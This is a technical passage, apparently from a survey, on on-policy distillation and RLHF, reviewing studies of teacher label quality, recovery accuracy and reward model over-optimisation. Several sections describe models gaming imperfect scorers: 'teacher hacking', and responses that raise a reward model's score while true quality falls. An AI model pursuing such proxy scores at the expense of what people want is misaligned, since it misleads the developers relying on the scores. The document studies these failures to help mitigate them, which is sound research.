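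*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) tries to recover some of this from teachers whose reasoning is hidden. It prompts the teacher for a brief solution and then for expansions of it, and trains the student only on the visible solution text. This gives the student more steps to copy, but they still come from the teacher's own solution and don't address the student's mistakes.

A developer can get closer to DAgger by giving the teacher a text that the student has begun and asking it to continue. The continuation is a written label that may contain the correction that a score for the student's token would leave out. Song and Zheng describe a method called DASD that does this, but it collects the continuations before the student trains on them, so training can lead the student to states that the collection does not cover.

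GAD (2025) instead gives feedback on responses that the student has just written. Like the imitation methods that Swamy and colleagues analysed, it uses a discriminator, which rewards the student for responses that look like the teacher's and keeps learning as the student changes. ROPD, another method in Song and Zheng's survey, produces a list of criteria for each prompt by contrasting the teacher's responses with the student's, and rewards the student for meeting them.

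With these rewards, the student again trains on its own states, but each reward scores a whole response and so lacks the detail of token scores. In the pens example, such a reward could be low without showing that the error began with the product. In GAD, the teacher also never labels the student's text. It supplies examples of good responses, and the discriminator has to evaluate the student's mistakes.

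### When the student's actions change the world

An agent's state includes more than the text it has written. Song and Zheng also count the replies of its tools and whatever the agent can see of its memory. A teacher can still read the record of a run and score the student's tokens, using the tools' replies only as context. But those tokens may be commands that delete files or send messages, with effects that persist outside the record.

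This makes early mistakes harder to penalise. Suppose an agent deletes a file in its third turn and needs it in its thirtieth. The deletion may have looked reasonable at the time, even to the teacher, and the commands in between may be sensible too. Local scores would then show little disagreement, even though the run was bound to fail. Penalising early actions for later problems would help only if the teacher's scores eventually reflected the failure, so developers may also need to reward the agent for completing the task.

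Collecting the student's states also becomes harder when the student is an agent. A program can copy an unfinished text and resume it any number of times, but resuming an agent's run requires restoring its files, web pages and accounts to the same condition. Cutting runs short saves computation on mathematics problems, but it leaves an agent without practice in the late stages of its task.

A developer could have the teacher perform the first 20 turns and then hand over to the student. The student's next action is new, but as Song and Zheng point out, the teacher produced the history behind it, and the student might never have reached that state by itself. Letting the teacher step in during a run similarly affects every later state, as when the expert takes some of the actions in DAgger.

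The teacher's help also depends on whether the damage can still be repaired. If a backup of the deleted file exists, the teacher can give high probability to the command that restores it. Without a backup, the recoverability u may be as large as the cost of the whole remaining task, and training can only make the deletion rarer.

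## What happens when the teacher is wrong about the student's unfamiliar text?

A student that trains on its own text learns from the states it will meet in use, but its teacher has to label text that the teacher would rarely write. The teacher's own training data seldom includes the middle of a weaker model's failed solution. The teacher's labels on such text are often worse, and in some experiments students solved fewer problems as they matched their teacher more closely.

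DAgger's guarantee takes the expert's labels as correct. Suppose instead that, in the states the learner reaches, the label differs from an ideal overseer's choice with probability δ, and that the learner departs from the label with probability ε. The learner then departs from the ideal choice in at most ε + δ of those states, and the bound on its cost becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε + δ),

where π* is now the ideal overseer. For a run of 100 steps with u at 5 and ε at 1%, having 5% of the labels wrong raises the maximum extra cost from 5 to 30. More training on the same teacher's labels can lower ε but not δ.

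### How often a teacher can finish a student's solution

Zhang and colleagues measure the problem with *recovery accuracy*. They let the student write a complete solution, keep the first part of it, have the teacher continue from there, and check the final answer:

Rec(r) = P(the final answer is correct when the teacher continues after the first fraction r of the student's solution).

At r = 0 this is the teacher's ordinary accuracy. Some of the unfinished solutions contain no mistake, so a success does not always involve a recovery, despite the name. The table shows averages over five sets of competition problems for two teachers, each continuing its own student's work.

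| Share of the student's solution kept | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.99% | 46.63% |
| 25% | 32.76% | 40.32% |
| 50% | 28.91% | 37.08% |
| 75% | 24.82% | 37.73% |
| 90% | 22.36% | 36.51% |
| Student working alone | 12.49% | 29.58% |

A student that resumes its own unfinished solution should do about as well as when it starts afresh, because the new ending is another sample from the same model. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the student's ordinary accuracy as a baseline. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, beats that baseline by 48.50 points when it starts the problem itself, but by only 9.87 points when it continues after the first 90% of a student's solution.

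The paper does not test the teachers on their own unfinished solutions, so it cautions that a long context or a difficult continuation could also have lowered the scores. But as with the student, if Qwen3-4B continued its own text, it should score close to its usual 61% wherever the text broke off. The likelier cause is therefore something in the student's text, either mistakes that would mislead any model or a way of writing that this teacher handles badly. Nearly three quarters of Qwen3-4B's total drop in score came within the first quarter of the student's text, which may mean that the teacher adopted the student's way of working as well as its mistakes.

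### Mistakes or unfamiliar writing?

*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorted the student's solutions by whether they ended in the right answer. The teacher was the same model as the student but could also see a reference solution. Its accuracy fell markedly when it had to continue from longer portions of incorrect solutions, but stayed stable or rose with longer portions of correct ones. Length alone therefore does not explain the decline, and the teacher often failed to recover from the student's errors even with a reference solution.

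Sorting solutions by outcome creates some of this contrast. A longer opening portion of a failed solution is more likely to include the mistake that made it fail, so any model would be less likely to recover when continuing from it.

*O²PD* (2026) gave the student and the teacher each other's unfinished solutions to continue. Working alone, the student solved 73.8% of 500 mathematics problems and the teacher solved 85.8%. The student did better the more of the teacher's text it received, so a long passage by another model is not harmful in itself. The teacher, however, did worse the more of the student's text it received.

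Text can be unfamiliar to the teacher even when it is good. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) distilled a Qwen3-8B teacher into a 4-billion-parameter student on multi-turn tasks, varying only which model had written the earlier turns. The student did best when the teacher had written them, and worse when a larger or stronger model had. Since a stronger model presumably makes fewer mistakes, unfamiliarity alone seems to have made the teacher's labels worse. This evidence is indirect because the experiment measured the trained student, not the labels.

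### Closer to the teacher and less often right

In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested on-policy distillation where most of the student's text is wrong. From 8,000 mathematics problems, they selected 1,034 that their student, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved at most three quarters of the time. They trained it on 904 of these with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and tested it on AIME'24. During training, the KL divergence between student and teacher kept falling, but so did the student's accuracy on AIME'24.

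The pens example shows how this could happen. The teacher penalises the wrong product, but its labels for all later tokens build on that product. The student gets better at predicting how the teacher would continue from there, which lowers the KL and makes the rest of the wrong solution more likely. A failed solution to a competition problem may contain thousands of tokens after its first mistake, so most of the labels can build on that mistake.

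All eight configurations that Yang and colleagues counted lost accuracy. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of eight results in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.0078. But this overstates the evidence against on-policy distillation, because one of the eight used no teacher and another imitated reference solutions. For the five closely matched configurations alone, the probability is 0.063.

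The size of the loss is also uncertain because the test has only 30 problems. Three training runs with the same configuration changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The untrained student scored 46.7% in one evaluation and 40.0% in two others.

The same training program did help a different student, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, which improved from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation works when most of the student's text is correct and can reinforce mistakes when most of it is wrong. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in the student, the teacher and the difficulty of the problems. The teacher may have been unable to solve many of the 904 hard problems even when it started the solution itself, and the student may have overfitted to such a small set.

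A lack of capacity is a less likely explanation. Putting a full reference solution in the student's prompt raised its accuracy by 26.9 points on the 116 of 800 sampled problems that it did not always solve. The student could therefore use the right information when it had it. However, training it directly on reference solutions lowered its test score by 11.7 points in a single run, so correct labels on text it had not written did not help either.

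A student that agrees less with its teacher can also perform better. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) compares training methods and finds that the one with the highest success rate, 53.9%, ended with the lowest agreement between student and teacher, 57.3%. Agreement in the control runs ranged from 62.5% to 78.1%. But that method used about three times as many teacher tokens, which may account for its lead.

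### Teachers that can solve the problem but cannot teach it

A teacher's labels may be of little use even when the teacher is better than the student at the task. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) identifies two conditions for distillation to succeed. The teacher and student must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student's training has not already covered.

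To test the first condition, researchers trained copies of the same student with two teachers of similar accuracy. One teacher's most likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start of training, and the student learned more from that teacher. The other teacher's overlap with its student caught up later in training, but that student's accuracy did not.

The test of the second condition paired a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same DeepSeek training pipeline. The student hardly improved with this teacher, but it improved substantially with a version of the 7-billion-parameter teacher that had gone through further reinforcement learning.

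They then reversed the process, taking a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved and distilling it from its own earlier version. The model lost nearly everything it had gained. With the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher instead, the student fell to about the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student had at the start. On the student's text, the larger model's labels must have been almost the same as those of the weak earlier version.

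Zhang and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter teacher and 1.5-billion-parameter student, and ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's average only from 29.58% to 30.20%, even though this teacher's recovery accuracy had fallen fairly little. Qwen3-4B's recovery accuracy fell much further, yet its student improved from 12.49% to 31.52%, more than the 28.91% that the teacher achieved from the middle of the student's original solutions. Recovery accuracy alone therefore does not predict a student's gain. A teacher may label the next token well without being able to finish the solution, and a student that improves early in its solutions soon stops writing the text on which the teacher did badly.

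Li and colleagues also found that their student did better with a limit of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens per response than with shorter or longer limits. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable in its later stages. In the 15,000-token runs, the student's next-token predictions first became very uncertain near the end of its responses, and this uncertainty spread back towards the beginning as training continued. In a separate test on responses longer than 16,000 tokens, the teacher took over from the student at different points. Its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after the first 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000. Li and colleagues doubt that on-policy distillation will extend easily to agents, whose runs can be much longer.

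The 7-billion-parameter teacher failed to improve its student, even though it ranked solutions about as accurately as a teacher that succeeded. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, it gave the correct one the higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the failing teacher's token scores pull the student in different directions and partly cancel out, but they have not tested this.

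### When the scores miss the problem

*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines which student outputs the teacher scores highly. The student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the teacher was a reasoning model of the same size. In one example the student fell into a loop of repeated text, and the teacher's scores barely penalised it because the teacher also gave the repetition high probability.

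Most of the student's tokens got negative scores, because the student usually gave its own choice a higher probability than the teacher did. The few tokens with positive scores therefore dominated the training, and many of them were common filler words that contributed little to the solution.

Some labels were wrong only because the two models split text into tokens differently. If a student writes the marker that opens its reasoning using tokens that the teacher would never use there, the teacher gives the first token a very low probability, even though both models would have produced the same characters.

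Fu and colleagues replaced the score for a single token with a comparison of both models' probabilities over the teacher's most likely tokens. Standard on-policy distillation had raised the student's average on five mathematics tests from 28.2 to 36.4, and the new comparison raised it to 41.7. But ignoring the problematic markers in the standard method gave 40.7, so much of the trouble may have come from mismatched tokens. Li and colleagues found that scoring only the student's token worked about as well as comparing many tokens, but their teacher was a retrained version of the student, which should largely avoid such mismatches. Comparing more tokens would not necessarily break a loop, since the teacher's most likely tokens there also continue it.

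### Is the teacher's score "unhackable"?

Language models can often hack a reward model by finding outputs that score highly without being what people wanted. Thinking Machines call the reverse KL "unhackable" by contrast, but they qualify this by saying that a low value corresponds to desirable behaviour "from the teacher model's point of view". A student that copies its teacher's wrong answer is also behaving desirably by that standard.

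Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, asked whether a student can exploit a teacher's imperfections in the way that a model exploits a reward model's. With an ordinary teacher this is hard to measure, because there is nothing more accurate to compare the student with. They therefore put a third model, the *oracle*, above the teacher and treated its responses as the truth. The oracle had 3 billion parameters. Teacher and student both started by training on a limited number of the oracle's responses, and the student then learned only from the teacher. In their terms, *teacher hacking* occurs when, as training goes on,

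distance(student, teacher) falls while distance(student, oracle) rises.

Both distances were measured on prompts held back from training. Using new prompts distinguishes teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also stop getting closer to the teacher on those prompts.

Hacking appeared when the student made many passes over a fixed set of teacher responses. In one experiment, a student with 250 million parameters learned from a teacher with 800 million to summarise news articles. Over 50 passes, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but it got closer to the oracle only at first and then began to move away from it.

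Hacking did not appear when either the teacher or the student wrote new responses for each pass, so the student did not have to train on its own states to avoid it. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the absence of hacking to the diversity of the data, and found that more varied prompts or a larger fixed set of teacher responses also helped. They also found a warning sign that does not require an oracle. The student's distance from the teacher falls along a smooth power-law curve at first, then departs from it when hacking begins.

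Fresh data can stop a student from exploiting accidental features of a fixed dataset, but it does not correct the teacher's errors. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would be as far from the oracle as the teacher is. The models were also small, and tasks such as summarising and translation involve responses much shorter than a long chain of reasoning. The students in Yang and colleagues' experiment generated fresh text throughout, and they too moved closer to their teacher while their answers got worse. If that result holds up, fresh data is not enough when most of it is wrong.

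### Using fewer of the teacher's labels

Developers can discard the labels they trust least, ask the teacher for better ones, or train the teacher to give better ones. The table compares four repairs. The results come from Li and colleagues, Gan and colleagues, *Teacher Should Think Ahead* by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), and Zhang and colleagues, in row order. Where there are two scores, they are averages on mathematics tests with standard on-policy distillation and with the repair. The gains are not directly comparable because the students and tests differ.

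| Repair | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the student's responses early | Best between 3,000 and 7,000 tokens | Later mistakes get no labels |
| Drop responses whose score conflicts with the result | 44.3 → 49.4 | A check of every final answer |
| Let the teacher write several tokens ahead | 33.7 → 38.0 | More text from the teacher |
| Retrain the teacher on the student's text | 31.5 → 35.3 | Reinforcement learning for the teacher, which lost 6.6 points of its own accuracy |

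Stopping early is the simplest repair, and it also reduces computation. *O²PD* found that training on only the opening of a response also brought the student closer to the teacher in the parts that followed, and worked better than training on the full response. A good opening probably keeps the student in states where it already knows how to continue. Stopping early would help less in tasks whose late stages require different skills.

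A fixed limit also discards useful labels on long responses that are going well. Gan and colleagues describe a method called Prune-OPD that detects signs that the student and teacher are drifting apart, gives later labels less weight, and cuts the response off when the drift gets too large.

Wang and colleagues shorten only the responses that end in a wrong answer. To choose the cutoff, they track the teacher's average uncertainty about the next token. Early on, this is nearly the same for correct and incorrect responses, but later it is higher for the incorrect ones. They cut the incorrect responses at the last point where the two averages cross.

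Wang and colleagues also choose the KL divergence according to the result, using the forward KL on correct responses and the reverse KL on incorrect ones. Let q be the teacher's probability for a token divided by the student's. The forward KL pushes the student towards that token with a strength of q − 1, and the reverse KL with a strength of ln q. If the teacher's probability is 100 times lower than the student's, the push is −0.99 with the forward KL and −4.6 with the reverse. If it is 10 times higher, the push is 9 with the forward KL and 2.3 with the reverse. On correct responses, the forward KL therefore adds good alternatives without strongly penalising what worked.

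### Checking the labels against the result

Gan and colleagues keep or discard each response as a whole. They average the teacher's token scores over the response and check whether the final answer is right. They keep a correct response if its average score is zero or higher, and an incorrect one if its average is zero or lower. They discard the rest because the teacher's scores would discourage a correct solution or encourage a wrong one.

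The filter discarded 48.6% of responses in training a Qwen3 student with 8 billion parameters. The average score was negative for 94.3% of all responses, so at most 5.7% can have been wrong answers that the teacher encouraged. At least 88% of the discarded responses must therefore have been correct answers with negative scores. A negative score doesn't necessarily mean the teacher was wrong, because the expected score at each position is minus the reverse KL, which is never positive. Even a good solution will therefore usually score below zero. The filter seems mainly to stop training from making correct solutions less likely.

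The discarded responses still contained useful information. A student trained only on them averaged 43.4, almost as much as the 44.3 from standard distillation and far above the untrained student's 26.3. Dropping only the correct responses with negative scores gave 45.3, dropping only the incorrect ones with positive scores gave 45.8, and dropping both gave 49.4.

The filter adds little training time because it reuses scores that the teacher has already provided. Training with it took 4.48 hours, compared with 4.38 for the standard method. Uni-OPD, an earlier method, took 14.41 hours and reached an average of 45.2. It compares several responses to the same problem, and if the correct ones don't score higher than the incorrect ones, it discards the group or adjusts the scores. It can't make this comparison when all the responses are right or all are wrong, which is common when a problem is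 very easy or very hard for the student.

### Letting the teacher write ahead

Zhou and colleagues have the teacher write short continuations as well as score the student's tokens. After "8 × 3 = 18", the teacher might write "Wait, 8 × 3 is 24", and the student would train on the whole phrase.

Zhou and colleagues found that a teacher becomes more certain of its next token as it continues from the student's text in its own words. It does not become more certain when the student writes the continuation. More certain labels are less noisy, but each extra word also takes the text further from what the student would have written. The result is the old problem of training on the teacher's states. They show that the error in the training signal from a continuation of m tokens is at most

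A/m + Bκm.

Here A reflects the teacher's uncertainty, κ limits how far the student and teacher diverge per token, and B sets the scale. The bound is lowest at length m = √(A/(Bκ)), so quadrupling κ halves the best length.

Of the six fixed lengths tested, from 2 to 16 tokens, 8 worked best on programming tasks. The full method adds continuations where the student and teacher disagree most about the student's token, and chooses a length for each. It kept 5.7 tokens on average and did slightly better than a fixed length of 8. With the smaller of the two students, it raised the average on programming tests from 57.7 to 61.2. With a larger student and teacher, the gain was only about 1 point in programming and 2.6 in mathematics.

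Choosing where to ask the teacher for a continuation mattered more than adjusting the continuation's length. Continuations at random points gave a programming average of 58.6. But a teacher can become more certain without becoming more accurate, and it may continue confidently from the wrong product to the wrong price. Continuations help most if the teacher detects the mistake within the first few tokens.

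### Training the teacher on the student's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues retrain the teacher before distillation begins. They collect solutions from the student, cut each one off at a random point, and have the teacher write eight endings. Reinforcement learning then makes endings with the right final answer more likely. Because the reward depends only on the answer, the teacher can correct the student's work or abandon it. The teacher then stays fixed, and distillation proceeds as usual.

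Reinforcement learning on the student's text raised the Qwen3-4B teacher's recovery accuracy from 28.91% to 49.88% when it continued from the middle of the student's solutions, and from 22.36% to 47.68% when it continued after 90% of a solution. The teacher's accuracy from the start of a problem fell from 60.99% to 54.39%, but the student's average still rose from 31.52% with the original teacher to 35.30% with the retrained one. When the teacher instead received the same amount of reinforcement learning from the start of each problem, the student's average rose only to 31.97%.

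The advantage was smaller with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher. Reinforcement learning from the start of each problem raised its student's average from 30.20% to 32.36%, and training on the student's text raised it to 33.23%. So most of that gain came from further training of any kind, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that this teacher had little new to teach its student. In a third pairing the gain was 0.82 points, too small to rely on without repeated training runs.

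*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect across eight tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the teacher's accuracy on unfinished student solutions by only 0.50 points, to 54.15%. Training on the student's text raised it by a further 0.9 to 4.3 points, depending on where the solution broke off. Again, the teacher became less accurate when solving problems from the start.

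As the student improves, it stops making some of the mistakes the teacher trained on and may make new ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second round with fresh text from the improved student, and the student's average score rose from 35.30% to 36.57%. Both models also had more training in that round, so the fresh text may not account for all of the gain. The results also don't show that retraining the teacher is a better use of computing than distilling for longer.

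A less demanding option is to make the student's text more familiar to the teacher. Li and colleagues first trained a student to copy 200,000 of the teacher's responses, then switched to on-policy distillation. At the switch, the tokens this student considered likely overlapped more with the teacher's than those of a student that had skipped the copying, and it ended up more accurate. The extra training on the teacher's text may also have contributed to the gain in accuracy. Even presenting the problems in the format used in the teacher's own training improved the results.

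Retraining the teacher and filtering by result both need a reliable way to check final answers. Such checks exist in mathematics and programming, but not for tasks like giving good advice or writing a fair summary. People or another model would have to judge those responses, and they may also be wrong about text unlike any they have judged before.

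## What happens in RLHF when the model moves away from what humans have judged?

In RLHF, a language model trains on its own text, but that text is scored by a reward model trained on people's judgements of earlier text. As the language model changes, its scores tend to become less reliable, and further training can raise the scores while the answers get worse. Fresh human judgements reduce the problem, though in simulations they have not removed it.

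### New text with old judgements

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the usual loop:

1. A language model that has already trained on example answers writes two responses to each of many prompts.
2. People say which response in each pair they prefer.
3. A reward model trains to predict their choices.
4. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. This step repeats, often thousands of times.

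The reward model gives each response a score R. The usual assumption is that a difference in scores determines how often people prefer one response to another:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A 73% of the time, and if it scores three points more, 95% of the time.

Step 4 is on-policy, but nobody has judged the new responses. DAgger would ask the expert to label them. RLHF instead scores them with a reward model, which learned to imitate the overseer from the responses in step 1. The reward model is therefore a learner too, and training the language model shifts the responses it must score away from the distribution it was trained on.

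Reinforcement learning also makes the reward model's errors more harmful than random errors would be. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds of response more common.

### Judging before training or during it

In the original version of RLHF, people gave feedback throughout training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience. The agents kept training in the meantime, and the reward model was trained on all the comparisons so far. People made comparisons most often at the start, when the reward model had been trained least, and then less often, but they never stopped altogether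 because the agents kept reaching new situations.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. An untrained player loses most points, so the early clips probably showed many losses and very few wins. A reward model trained on those clips could learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good.

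The comparisons in this test came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. The labels were correct, so the problem was that they covered only the agent's early play. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback during reinforcement learning, not just before it.

### True quality rises, then falls

Measuring this effect in language models takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Next they trained a language model to raise a small model's score, the *proxy score*, and tracked the large model's score,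 which they treated as the true one. Both scores rose at first, but later the true score fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is called *over-optimisation*.

They also tested a simpler method, *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the reward model selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. From 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. From 30,000, it selected one about a pothole, with a true score slightly higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions are erratic, but the pattern is much smoother when averaged over many questions.

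Gao and colleagues measured how far a model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the starting model, averaged over the trained model's responses. With the starting model's average score set to zero, the true score R followed these curves:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much true quality improves as the model moves, and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that quality. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger language model started out better but reached its peak quality at nearly the same distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the results at 60,000.

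The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The curve below uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| Distance d | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (the peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 9.0 | 80 | 1.10 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

For any α and β, the formula implies that a model loses 39% of its best gain at twice the peak distance and all of it at 2.7 times the peak distance.

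Gao and colleagues think the fall in the true score comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model may keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping. Random noise in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both vary equally. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so the true score rises only half as much as the proxy score, but it still rises.

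### What the KL penalty protects against

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score for moving away from the starting model. For a response y to a prompt x, the language model then trains to increase

R(x, y) − λ ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the current model, π₀ is the starting model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own responses, the penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. It keeps the model near the kind of text that people judged.

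In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty affected the true score in the same way as stopping early. The true score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. A penalty can therefore keep a model from going past the peak, but in these experiments it didn't raise the peak. The developer also has to know where the peak is, and can't tell from the proxy score because it keeps rising.

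Another weakness of the KL divergence is that it is an average. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that a model can stay within a modest KL limit and still make some responses enormously more common. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad response once in a billion attempts, and the trained model gives it once in a hundred. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.15, compared with 20 at the peak in the table above, even though the response is ten million times as common. It's very unlikely that anybody has ever judged a response like it, and if the reward model overrates it, a small KL divergence offers little protection.

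How far a model can usefully move also depends on how many judgements there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, imagine a large set of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. People compare M pairs, chosen in advance. If K is the limit on the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain over the starting model is at most

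σ √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. A model can at best choose well among the responses that people compared, and the maximum of many random draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. If p is 1, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises this limit by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. By this account, a developer should let the KL limit grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

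In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, the highest true score did grow roughly as the square root of ln M, though ln M fitted almost as well. The theory makes the strong assumption that a judgement of one response carries no information about any other, whereas reward models are meant to generalise. It also leaves out the case where people go on to judge the trained model's responses.

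### What new text adds without new judgements

Some methods use neither a reward model nor newly generated text. The best known, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the language model on the original comparisons, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Such methods are called *offline*, as opposed to *online* methods, which train on text the current model generates. Offline methods over-optimise too, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits them.

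Online and offline training can start from the same human judgements, so comparing them isolates the effect of training on the model's own text. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared them on four datasets, using the same training objective for both and a large preference model in place of people. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence, and its best results were better on all four datasets.

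Tang and colleagues then saved all the text and labels from an online run and trained a new model on them. When the data stayed in its original order, the new model repeated the online run. When they shuffled the data thoroughly, the new model did little better than with ordinary offline training on most of the datasets, although it had seen everything the online model had. Light shuffling did no harm. Training on the high-quality text from the end of the online run did not help much either. Offline training went better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. These results suggest that a model learns most from text close to what it currently writes. But when the training objective was only to imitate the preferred response, shuffled data worked about as well as online training.

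Song and colleagues attribute the gap to models that the preference data doesn't rule out. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each and almost never gives C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time. With λ at 1, DPO trains the model only to make A one and a half times as likely as B. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% meets this condition, but so does one that gives A 30%, B 20% and C 50%. Nobody has judged C, so both models have the same DPO loss. In online training, the second model would generate C and receive a very large KL penalty.

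"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning via Coverage" proves that offline methods such as DPO need data that covers everything the model could write. For online methods, it is enough for the data to cover what models within a certain KL divergence of the starting model would write, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded. The paper also tests DPO with an added KL penalty, calculated on text that the model writes during training. On a summarising task, the penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%, and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49. The model's own text helped even though neither a person nor a reward model had scored it.

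*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that the advantage of online training is harder to explain. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and generating more text adds none. The paper proves that online and offline training lead to the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. Yet in its summarising experiments, online training did better than offline training with the same starting model, human data and training objective.

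They doubt that the benefit comes from the model's own text itself, because the labels on that text are only the reward model's extrapolations from the old comparisons. They also don't think the KL penalty fully explains it, since adding one to DPO narrows the gap without closing it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped either. They propose that judging is easier to learn than writing. A fairly simple reward model may need few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among language models that do best by some simple standard. Consistent with this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size. If they are right, the advantage of online training should shrink in tasks where a good answer is as easy to produce as to recognise.

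Swamy and colleagues also question whether the usual argument from imitation learning applies to RLHF. A language model can't delete a token the way a driver can steer back onto the road, so it isn't obvious what the model would learn from seeing its own mistakes. This objection seems fair for models writing summaries of a few dozen words, but less so for models that reason at length and can correct themselves.

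The three explanations conflict less than they appear to. Tang and colleagues count their shuffling result as evidence against the data coverage explanation, but a model trained on shuffled data develops differently from the online model and may end up writing responses that the data does not contain, so coverage in Song and colleagues' sense can still fail. And a reward model that is easy to learn is most useful if the language model supplies it with the text that needs judging.

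None of this updates the old judgements. Tang and colleagues also tested their preference model on text from successive stages of an online run. It judged the text more accurately than the language models did, but became less accurate as the text moved away from its training data.

### Collecting new judgements as the model changes

Reward models tend to be least reliable where scores are high. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes this to the first round of data, which comes from a model whose responses are mostly mediocre. The reward model is therefore trained on few excellent answers, but is later used to compare them.

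Researchers at Anthropic addressed this by repeating the whole loop, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers compared responses from updated models, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and a new language model and began again. They used several versions at once, from different rounds and stages of training, so that the comparisons did not all come from one model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on a fixed set of comparisons.

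Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts for this procedure. If a model covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, its true score becomes

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

In the example above, a model that went straight to a distance of 9.0 ended with a true score of 1.10. If the developer instead stops at 4.5, collects new judgements and then goes another 4.5, the formula gives 3.59, twice the score at the first peak. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Even then, new judgements reduce only the loss from leaving the old data, and the loss from random noise remains.

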